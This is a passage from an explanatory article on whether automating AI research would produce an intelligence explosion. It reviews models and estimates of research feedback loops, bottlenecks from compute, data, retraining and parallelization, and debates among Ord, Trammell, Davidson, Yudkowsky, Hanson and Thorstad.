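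The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent points on the index are probably worth more to researchers than earlier ones. The calibration therefore can't show that AI research is safely below the threshold. The note for METR describes the calibration as "very loose" and names the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the model.

### What could weaken the loop

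Any of the three factors can shrink as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues discuss several possible bottlenecks, including human judgment about which experiments are worth running, computing power for those experiments, and training data. They expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" instead of an explosion. Suppose two necessary processes each make up half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times cheaper raises that only to 1.98 times, and further improvement can never bring it to 2. Progress on the process AI can improve could look self-amplifying for a while and then stop.

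Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Studies of past progress found larger gains from new algorithms in big training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only up to the scale of the computer it runs on. In that case, if the supply of chips stopped growing, machine researchers could keep inventing better algorithms without making AI any more capable.

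The loop might also keep going but produce abilities too narrow for a Singularity, since it only needs AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct. AI could then advance rapidly in software and mathematics while work that is harder to check changed slowly. Research on algorithms would accelerate explosively without yet transforming human affairs. A narrow system might still discover a method that gives later systems broad abilities, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

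### Feedback from other industries

So far the supply of computing power has been fixed or has come from outside the loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) make it part of the loop. They model an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more machine researchers, who improve the software. Alongside this technological feedback loop there is an economic one, in which better technology raises output and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

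The software and economic loops can cross the threshold together even if neither could alone. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues adapt for AI, the loops' strengths add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7, growth accelerates once the economic loops contribute more than 0.3. The economy could even be a single AI company, whose revenue pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening, although companies still finance much of their spending with investors' money.

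Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and automates just 5% of the work in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense within six years. The simulation starts with full automation of software research, so the six years don't include the time needed to get there, and the estimate doesn't apply if people will always have to do some of that research. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks in other tasks don't prevent the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, so they could prevent it if automation spreads slowly.

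Past progress enters the model only through the calibration, so it affects the six years but not the condition for explosive growth.

### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the technological feedback in AI into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other methods that don't require more computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design and research work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, and the better chips then run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build more chip factories, and the additional chips run more AI.

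They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip design, then factory building. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own work and collect data on it. Chip design is more varied, and much of the knowledge passes directly from experienced engineers to apprentices. Building factories requires capable robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates for each loop the probability that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work. It describes itself as a rough research note.

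| Loop | Main delay | Accelerates on its own | Accelerates together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce a stock of new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% |

The software loop gets the lowest probability because estimates of its r range from below 1 to above 1. For chip technology, doubling all research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought adjusts this figure up and down to reach about four, which leaves some room for error even though experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits.

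The argument about chip production relies less on past data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r starts at about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it further. Scarce raw materials would lower it. Forethought replies that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past, but this again extends a historical trend to much faster growth.

Forethought adds the r values of the loops that operate together. The equation L = CA shows why this works for software and chips. If doubling research effort produces 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of computing power, total machine labour doubles 1.2 times, so the two loops together can sustain acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

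If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them was strong enough on its own would be more than 96%, even without adding up their r values. Forethought puts the combined probability at only 90% because the loops could all fail for the same reason. For instance, if greater intelligence turned out to help little with research, every loop would be weaker.

All of these figures leave out deliberate limits and other human obstacles, so Forethought says the overall chance of acceleration is lower. One such obstacle is local opposition, which, according to Cunningham and colleagues, led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would affect the two chip loops most directly, because software research can continue for a while on the chips a company already has.

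The loop that is most likely to accelerate is also the slowest. If r for software is 0.8, AI could still cross the threshold once it also designs chips or builds factories, but each round of improvement would take many months or years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore expect an explosion to be least sudden if it needs all three loops.

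## How sudden could the final phase be?

AI research speeds up past the threshold, but the acceleration could take months or decades. A model that reaches infinity at a fixed date seems to describe the most sudden ending possible. Ord finds that whether a feedback loop has such a date depends less on how much each generation of AI improves on the last than on how quickly the generations follow one another.

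### Acceleration without an infinity

Ord starts from a general growth equation, dA/dt = f(A), in which the speed of progress can depend on capability in any way, not just through a power. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). As with the power equation, adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, capability becomes infinite at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. (He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, because otherwise progress would stop on the way.)

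The condition is easier to see in terms of doublings. In the table, capability starts at 2, and each equation has a constant that makes the first doubling take 12 months.

| f(A) is proportional to | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | never |
| A log A | 7 months | 5 months | 3.9 months | never |
| A (log A)² | 4 months | 2 months | 1.2 months | 2 years |
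| A² | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 2 years |

If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so growth is super-exponential. But the doubling time doesn't shrink fast enough for A to become infinite in a finite time. A doubles 1,023 times in the first ten years and about a million times in the first twenty. If the logarithm is squared, A becomes infinite after two years.

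Ord gives an example of how A log A could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's output rises in proportion to log A because there are more colleagues to learn from. He admits that this case is narrow, since any increase in the difficulty of research could break the relationship. He would consider the case minor if growth were continuous.

The difference between the second row and the last two would hardly matter to anyone living through it. A thousand doublings multiply capability by a number with more than 300 digits, and real progress would hit some limit long before that.

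### Improvements arrive in cycles

In practice, gains don't speed up research at once, because developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help them build the next. Ord therefore counts cycles. If Aₙ is capability after n cycles, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose that f(A) is A² and capability starts at 1. Over five cycles it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and after the sixth it is above 10 trillion. The continuous version of the equation reaches infinity in the time of one cycle. The version with cycles never reaches infinity, however steeply f rises, because a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total.

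An infinity therefore requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time. Under Ord's theorem, capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without bound. Even enormous gains aren't enough if the cycle times shrink too slowly for their total to be finite.

Two hypothetical loops start with a capability of 1, and the first cycle of each takes a year. In the first loop, each cycle takes half as long as the last but raises capability by only 1 point. In the second, every cycle takes a year and multiplies capability by ten.

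| Cycles completed | Halving cycles: time | Halving cycles: capability | Fixed cycles: time | Fixed cycles: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 2 | 1 year | 10 |
| 2 | 18 months | 3 | 2 years | 100 |
| 3 | 21 months | 4 | 3 years | 1,000 |
| 10 | 17 hours before the end of month 24 | 11 | 10 years | 10 billion |
| 20 | 1 minute before the end of month 24 | 21 | 20 years | 10²⁰ |

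When each cycle takes half as long as the one before, the cycles add up to a finite time, here 24 months, as the doublings do in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. Capability therefore passes every bound by then. With cycles of fixed length, only two rounds fit into the same period, and only a finite number by any later date.

The table also shows why reaching infinity is a poor measure of suddenness. One second before the halving loop reaches infinity, capability is only 26. The fixed loop never reaches infinity, but it multiplies capability ten-billion-fold in a decade.

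In one of Ord's own comparisons, the loop that grows far faster at first is the one that never reaches a singularity. Its nth cycle takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability, A, by 2 to the power of A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four cycles, which take just over two years. This loop has no singularity because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. In the other loop, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. This loop reaches a singularity after about 100 years, but a year beforehand capability has risen by only about 460.

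Ord concludes that super-exponential growth that never becomes infinite, which seemed a minor case in the continuous model, is the default once improvements arrive in cycles. Ord's theorem is correct, but it classifies loops by what happens after infinitely many cycles. Estimating how much warning people would get requires knowing the length of the next few cycles and the gain from each.

### How short can a cycle get?

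Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring cycle times arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pre-training, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. An AI agent might take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so these fast improvements would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

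If cycles have a minimum length, Ord finds the following sequence plausible:

1. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. Growth in this phase is super-exponential.
3. Cycles reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

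Suppose that each cycle of improvement makes AI 10% more capable. The first cycle takes a year and each later one is 10% shorter, down to a minimum of one month. Capability grows by 10% in the first year. After 24 cycles, which take 9.2 years, it has risen almost tenfold and the cycles have reached their minimum length. From then on, capability grows by about 214% a year, or a hundredfold every four years. If the cycles could keep getting shorter, capability would become infinite after exactly ten years, but with the one-month minimum it is only 23 times its starting level by then.

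The later phases don't require the exponential in the first one, and could also follow a period of linear growth.

An intelligence explosion could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord mentions possible limits such as the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and gaps in the training data, especially about things that people rarely put into words. Two explosions might therefore stop at different levels.

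Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But his warning about a tenfold speed-up holds even without an explosion. A laboratory three months ahead of a rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Each new model would also be a larger step up from the last, so society would have fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

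### A million researchers at once

Most models of the software loop assume that adding machine researchers can speed up progress without limit. If λ is 0.6 in Jones's equation, having about 870,000 times as many researchers would make progress 3,650 times as fast, enough to do ten years of work in a day.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, considers a very sudden final phase implausible. His example is a team of engineers trying to make a factory build robots more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

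AI research has the same problem in two forms. First, experiments and training runs contain steps that must wait for earlier steps. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only new technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Second, researchers have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other's ideas and combine their results. Machines should coordinate more easily than people, because machines can share code, experiment logs and even identical memories. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but expects that number to remain limited.

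He therefore adds parallelization technology to the standard model, meaning whatever allows more researchers to work productively at once. The software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. The amount of effective research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. This leads to three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research, the usual explosion follows.
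- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion follows more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

A simplified version shows how much the timing can change. Suppose technology advances in proportion to effective research, and every 1% improvement in technology increases the supply of research by 1.5%. Suppose also that technology is growing by 20% a year when parallelization starts to matter.

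| Rise in usable research for each 1% of progress | Growth exponent p | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.5 | 10 years |
| 1.2% | 1.2 | 25 years |
| 1% | 1 | never |

Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the scarcer of the two, so we can learn little from history about what happens when it no longer is. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, his model also rules out an explosion on fixed inputs. If they have improved faster, the question is still open. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and measuring the group size at which additional agents stop helping.

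Trammell's argument is strongest against models in which AIs only become more numerous. He acknowledges that each machine could also become more intelligent, and that a team of machines could eventually think in more varied ways than a human team. At present, though, copies of the same model share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

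### How fast and how large would a software explosion be?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden repeatedly simulated the software loop with a growth model, each time drawing random values for uncertain quantities such as the returns to research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They concluded that an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year. They gave about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into less than one.

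Software can't make ten years of progress if its limits are only five years of progress away. Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to those limits by asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. In a discussion of the paper, Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty is much greater than the range they used, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Their 20% therefore probably understates the chance of an extreme outcome, if the rest of the model is right.

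A later estimate allows for a much gentler acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip. Models that count only the number of researchers imply that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In the paper's model, extra copies of an AI can't make up for abilities it lacks, so the slower of these two kinds of progress determines whether research accelerates.

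Using recent data, the paper estimates the returns from growing capability at 3.45 and the returns from growing efficiency at 1.07. An explosion requires both to be above 1. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r − 1), where r is the lower of the two returns. At 1.07, the growth rate rises by only about 5% per doubling. The estimate for efficiency is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 2.52, each doubling would nearly triple the growth rate if the returns from capability were at least as high, while at 0.45 growth would slow down. An explosion occurs in 49% of the paper's simulations.

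The model covers only the computing power used to run machine researchers. It leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments, and both could slow or stop the loop.

### Training every generation from scratch

Training a leading model takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that this doesn't stop acceleration. Its central estimate is that software must double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. Developers who also want to train the next model in half the time can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing power.

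If software has to double five times to double the pace of progress, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If the first takes a month, all the doublings together take 7.7 months. Retraining raises the requirement from five doublings to six, which lengthens the total to 9.2 months, or about 20%. Retraining makes a greater difference when acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If software had to double only once to double the pace, retraining would raise this to two doublings and lengthen the explosion from 2 months to 3.4.

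This calculation assumes that training runs have already become shorter as research sped up. Forethought also modelled a more abrupt case, in which AI takes over research when training runs still last 100 days, and software suddenly starts improving about ten times as fast as it does today. Half of the computing power then goes into continual retraining. The table gives the time until software becomes infinitely good in the model.

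| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The lower rows also start from a faster pace, so they differ from the upper rows in more than acceleration. But in every row, retraining makes the explosion 2 to 3.5 times as long. Forethought considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely if training runs still take 100 days when it begins. Retraining slows the explosion most when automation comes as a surprise, because developers have not yet had a reason to shorten their training runs.

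Forethought's retraining model leaves out improvements that don't need retraining, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways to run the same model. These could make an explosion faster. But the infinities in the table require training runs to get shorter without limit. Forethought assumes that developers can do this by spreading training over enough chips, and says that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't. Trammell's point that some steps must wait for earlier ones is a reason to expect that developers can't keep shortening training runs forever.

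### Running out of data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to training data. It starts from the point when a company's AI alone would make as much research progress as its people alone. Because AI and people are good at different things, together they might progress about ten times as fast as people alone.

At that stage, AI would still need far more examples than a person to learn something new. It understands current methods because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, no such writing exists, so AI may be worse at using its own discovery than at using older methods. Developers could make up for this by having AI generate many examples, but that takes time and computing power. Data of better than human quality is also harder to get, since developers can't collect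 it by recording human experts at work.

Forethought expects these problems to lengthen every step by a similar proportion. If cycles would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on, making each 50% longer gives 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 24 months to 36, but each cycle still takes half as long as the one before. This depends on the factor of 1.5 staying the same. If it doubled with every cycle, each cycle would take 18 months and the acceleration would end. Forethought argues that the factor shouldn't grow because every new method starts without human writing about it, but has no measurements from AI beyond the human level.

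In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson predicts that "The market economy will find a way" around the data shortage. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, doubts that money can solve it within months. He says the need for data will definitely slow an explosion, because AI must first master researching new models. Davidson also expects a delay, so they disagree mainly about its length.

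### Scarce computing power

A shortage of computing power for experiments could be a more serious obstacle. If progress depends on testing ideas and a laboratory can test only 1,000 a month, having ten times as many machine researchers won't let it test 10,000. The researchers might choose better ideas or learn more from each test, but how far this can replace additional tests is an empirical question.

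In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so machine researchers could speed up progress even if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their alternative model accounts for the growing amount of computing power that frontier experiments need. In that model, the elasticity is about zero, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips.

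The two results come from the same study, which has limited data on wages and research computing. The results differ because of an assumption about whether small experiments show which methods will work in the largest models. If they do, labour can replace much of the computing power, but not if researchers have to test methods at nearly full scale.

Some new algorithms help most in large training runs. In its 2026 paper on data, Forethought therefore accepts that progress might be only half as fast if those runs stopped growing. That would halve r, for example from 1.5 to 0.75, which Forethought says could "very plausibly block" a software explosion. AI research could then still accelerate as the supply of chips grew, but the chip industry's growth would determine how fast.

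## How much does earlier progress change the likelihood?

Whether an explosion starts by a given date depends on two probabilities. AI has to be able to do AI research on its own by then, and its improvements have to amplify themselves once it can. If someone gives AI an 80% chance of getting that far by 2040, and a 50% chance of amplifying itself afterwards, the probability of an explosion that starts by 2040 is 40%. (This is slightly too simple, since AI research could cross the threshold while people still do some of the work.)

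If progress slows and the 80% falls to 30%, the total drops to 15%, but the 50% may be as well founded as before. To revise the 50%, a forecaster needs to know how much research the progress took, which a graph of capability over time doesn't show.

### Getting as far as the threshold

AI would take 90 years to rise from 10 to 100 on a scale of research ability if it gained 1 unit a year, but less than 13 years if it improved by 20% a year.

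Nobody knows the required level, so a forecaster has to spread the probability over a range. The table assumes that the level is between 30 and 3,000 and is equally likely to fall in each doubling. The numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the pace affects the probability of reaching that level by a given date.

| Progress from a level of 10 | Chance of arriving within 20 years | Within 50 years |
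|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a year | 0% | 15% |
| 10% a year | 18% | 80% |
| 20% a year | 55% | 100% |

A slow approach also leaves more time for something to stop it. If a war, a ban or a collapse in funding has a 1% chance each year of ending AI research for good, AI has an 88% chance of completing the 13-year approach but only a 40% chance of completing the 90-year one. Slow progress therefore lowers the probability that an explosion ever happens.

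Extending the 20% trend into the future also requires an assumption about what sustains it. If it depends on research spending that grows 50% a year, it will flatten when investors reach their limit. AI would then reach the threshold later, and the need for such heavy spending would also be evidence against a take-off at that point.

### How to estimate r from past growth

In Jones's equation, technology grows at a constant percentage rate only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. Let G be the growth rate of technology and N the growth rate of research input. L^λ then grows at the rate λN and A^β at the rate βG. Setting the two equal gives

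r = λ/β = G/N

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this division the naive method and recommend it for rough estimates.

The same 40% yearly improvement in a technology can count for or against an explosion, depending on how fast research input grew over the same period. If input grew by 25% a year, r is 40/25 = 1.6, which favours an explosion. If it grew by 60% a year, r is 40/60, or about 0.7, which counts against one. (Allowing for yearly compounding changes the 1.6 to 1.5 and leaves the other figure at about 0.7.)

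Once machines do the research on a fixed stock of chips, research input grows only as fast as the technology itself, here by 40% a year. That is more than the 25% needed to sustain the trend in one case, so progress speeds up, but less than the 60% needed in the other, so progress slows down.

By the same reasoning, a field that is progressing slowly can be a better candidate for an explosion than one that is progressing quickly. If technology improves by 2% a year while research input grows by 1%, r is 2. Machines may take a very long time to reach the threshold in such a field, but if they reach it, a take-off is more likely.

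The naive method can be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. Suppose a fixed number of researchers add the same amount of technology every year. Research input doesn't grow, so the method divides by zero and gives an infinite r. But constant additions mean that β is 1, so the true r equals λ, which is at most 1, and the standard model predicts no explosion. Linear progress from a constant workforce is therefore evidence against an explosion if machines will only add more labour of the same kind. This conclusion doesn't apply to Moravec's model with a quadratic speed-up, because the machines' contribution in that model rises with the square of knowledge.

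### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known measurements of r come from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared productivity growth in the United States with growth in research. According to *Estimating Idea Production*, productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research input grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27.

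Bloom and colleagues' own central estimate is 0.32, based on an assumed λ of 1 and an estimated β of about 3.1. With those values, an economy whose productivity has doubled needs 8.6 times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. If AI software behaved like the whole economy, automated research running on a fixed set of chips would slow down quickly.

These figures are less certain than they look because economists can't observe productivity directly. They calculate it from other data, and the result can depend heavily on their sources. For China after 1978, one set of estimates gives productivity growth of 3.6% a year and another gives roughly zero. An error that large in G leads directly to an error in r.

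The research input is uncertain too. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men. They also looked at many other technologies but dropped most of them because they couldn't match the progress with the research behind it. Cheaper light, for example, came from better electric generators as well as from fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

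Erdil and colleagues fitted a model with random shocks to the American data and got an r of 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06 if more research input does raise productivity. But they call the data "weak evidence that their input measure influences their output measure at all". Research input and productivity rose so closely together that the 66 yearly observations are only about as useful as three for distinguishing λ from β. A statistical test could not exclude a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect.

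That makes the low r for the American economy weak evidence about the economy and even weaker evidence about AI, but it doesn't mean research is useless.

### Estimates for AI software

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats software as arguably the closest available stand-in for AI research, and its estimates are higher. In computer vision, Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled.

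*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts from that figure and adjusts it to the conditions of an explosion that runs on a fixed stock of chips:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools improve as well | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
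| Researchers no longer get ever larger computers to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Most of these steps rest on little evidence. For the gain in capability, Davidson and Houlden chose to multiply by 2, because small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. The drop from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months.

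The estimate depends on which adjustments one accepts. Accepting only the upward ones gives 4, while rejecting those and accepting the two reductions for computing power gives about 0.6, even before returns start to fall. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their distribution puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which makes acceleration only slightly more likely than not.

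The estimate of 1.07 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also has a range that includes both outcomes. An earlier paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that an explosion was plausible, based on the returns to software research. But *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on the same estimates by Epoch AI's researchers, so their agreement is not a second confirmation.

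The main weakness is again the measure of research input. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with chess programs, where one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. If software improves by 40% a year, a narrow count that grows by 60% and a broad one that grows by 25% lead to opposite forecasts.

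Counting people also leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments. If the extra experiments caused part of the progress, the naive method overestimates the researchers' contribution. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that counts of papers miss ideas that come from other fields or pass from universities to companies. It finds suggestive evidence for an r above 1 in several areas of AI, but the uncertainties extend well below 1, and it recommends targeted experiments as the best way to make progress on the question.

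### How far should the evidence move anyone?

An illustrative calculation with Bayes' rule gives a sense of scale. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability that r for AI software is above 1. A study then reports an r of 1.4. Because the data are poor, the forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of such a result if r really is above 1, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The new probability is

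(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 46%

If AI has an 80% chance of reaching the threshold by 2040, the probability that an explosion starts by then rises from 24% to 37%. A second study of the same data should add very little.

Now suppose that AI capability rises faster than expected, but nobody knows whether research input rose faster too. The forecaster might raise the 80% to 95%, which brings the total to 44%. The 46% should stay the same, because the faster rise alone gives no information about returns. Raising both numbers because capability rose quickly would count the same evidence twice.

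### What a finite record leaves open

Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion, even from perfect measurements of returns over a finite stretch. His condition for an explosion depends on all the gains from here to infinity, and observations cover only a small part of that range.

For example, suppose capability grows with an exponent p of 1.5 until it reaches 1,000. Beyond that level, the model has a singularity if p stays at 1.5 but not if it falls to 0.5. Every observation below 1,000 would be the same in both cases. Weak early returns don't rule out an explosion either, because stronger returns later could make up for them.

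Ord still treats returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against. He suggests also looking at how the returns have been changing and how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink. He also warns that close to the border, a tiny difference changes the outcome, while measurements of intelligence are rough. The estimates for AI software are close to the border.

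This result matters less to people who care about a large rise in capability rather than infinity. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls linearly to zero at the limits of software. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, so progress speeds up for a while and then slows. Progress never becomes infinite, but several years' worth can still happen in one year. To predict this, a forecaster needs to know r only for the next stretch of progress, though past data don't cover even that.

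The limits on parallel work that Trammell describes also make an r above 1 weaker evidence for an explosion than an r below 1 is against one.

### When the researchers change

Past data might also mislead because they come from a world in which people did the research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued unchanged past the point where a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the law going. He seemed to think better chips would become harder to design at the same rate as the designers became more capable. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the two rates to match.

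He compares this with a mistake that the economist Robert Lucas criticised in 1976. Economists had seen that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, and the American central bank tried to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern came from a period when the bank was holding inflation down. Once it stopped, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old pattern shifted. Lucas concluded that to forecast the effects of a new policy, economists need a model of the causes behind the pattern.

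Moore's law similarly describes what engineers with human brains achieved per calendar year. Yudkowsky imagines engineers who think a million times faster, doing a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and asks whether anyone would still expect them to need eighteen months for the next generation of chips. It would be odd if their speed made no difference, though they wouldn't finish a million times sooner, because they would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

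Hanson defended the opposite approach, known as the outside view. People who plan their Christmas shopping in detail predict they will finish early, but they would predict more accurately if they asked when they finished last year. Hanson therefore prefers to compare the Singularity with earlier jumps in economic growth. He distrusts new theoretical concepts that nobody has tested on familiar cases.

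Yudkowsky replies that this works for Christmas because one Christmas is much like another. Kurzweil, however, compares the Singularity to Moore's law, Hanson compares it to the arrival of farming and industry, and an online critic compares it to the many failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky takes this disagreement as a sign that none of the comparisons is close enough. He also concedes that complicated models of hidden causes are hard to fit to limited data and can easily be wrong.

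Estimating r partly answers both Hanson and Lucas. It uses measured data, as Hanson wanted, and separates the difficulty of progress from the effort that went into it, as Lucas's argument requires. But the past data show the effect of hiring more human researchers, but not of researchers thinking faster or having better-designed minds. Yudkowsky expects both to help more than adding researchers does, arguing that no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. If he is right, historical estimates of r are too low.

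One of his arguments is too strong, however. He writes that any regular curve of increasing difficulty that prevented an explosion would also imply, falsely, that human engineers could never have improved computers exponentially. He thinks a sceptic would therefore have to believe that chips will suddenly become harder to design just as machines take over. This would follow if the number of engineers had stayed constant. But in the example where technology grew by 40% and research input by 60%, progress slows after automation even though difficulty rises smoothly and past growth was exponential.

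Yudkowsky makes a better argument about chips in the same paper. He observes that computing power has doubled faster than the investment behind it, which suggests an r above 1. Unlike Moore's law alone, this comparison of growth rates bears on self-amplification.

### Thorstad's objection

Yudkowsky gives a reason to distrust the old curve, but that alone is not a reason to expect an explosion. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes the claim he disputes: that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate, for a sustained period, until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Thorstad considers this claim extraordinary and thinks everyone should give it a very low probability until its defenders offer many excellent reasons for it.

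The available record gives reasons for doubt. Research tends to become less productive as people use up the easy ideas. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

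Even a slight decline in the gain from each round of self-improvement greatly reduces total growth over many rounds. If the first round makes a machine 10% more intelligent and each later gain is 5% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.5%, about 9%, and so on), its intelligence levels off at seven times its starting level. Constant gains of 10% would take it past a hundred times that starting level.

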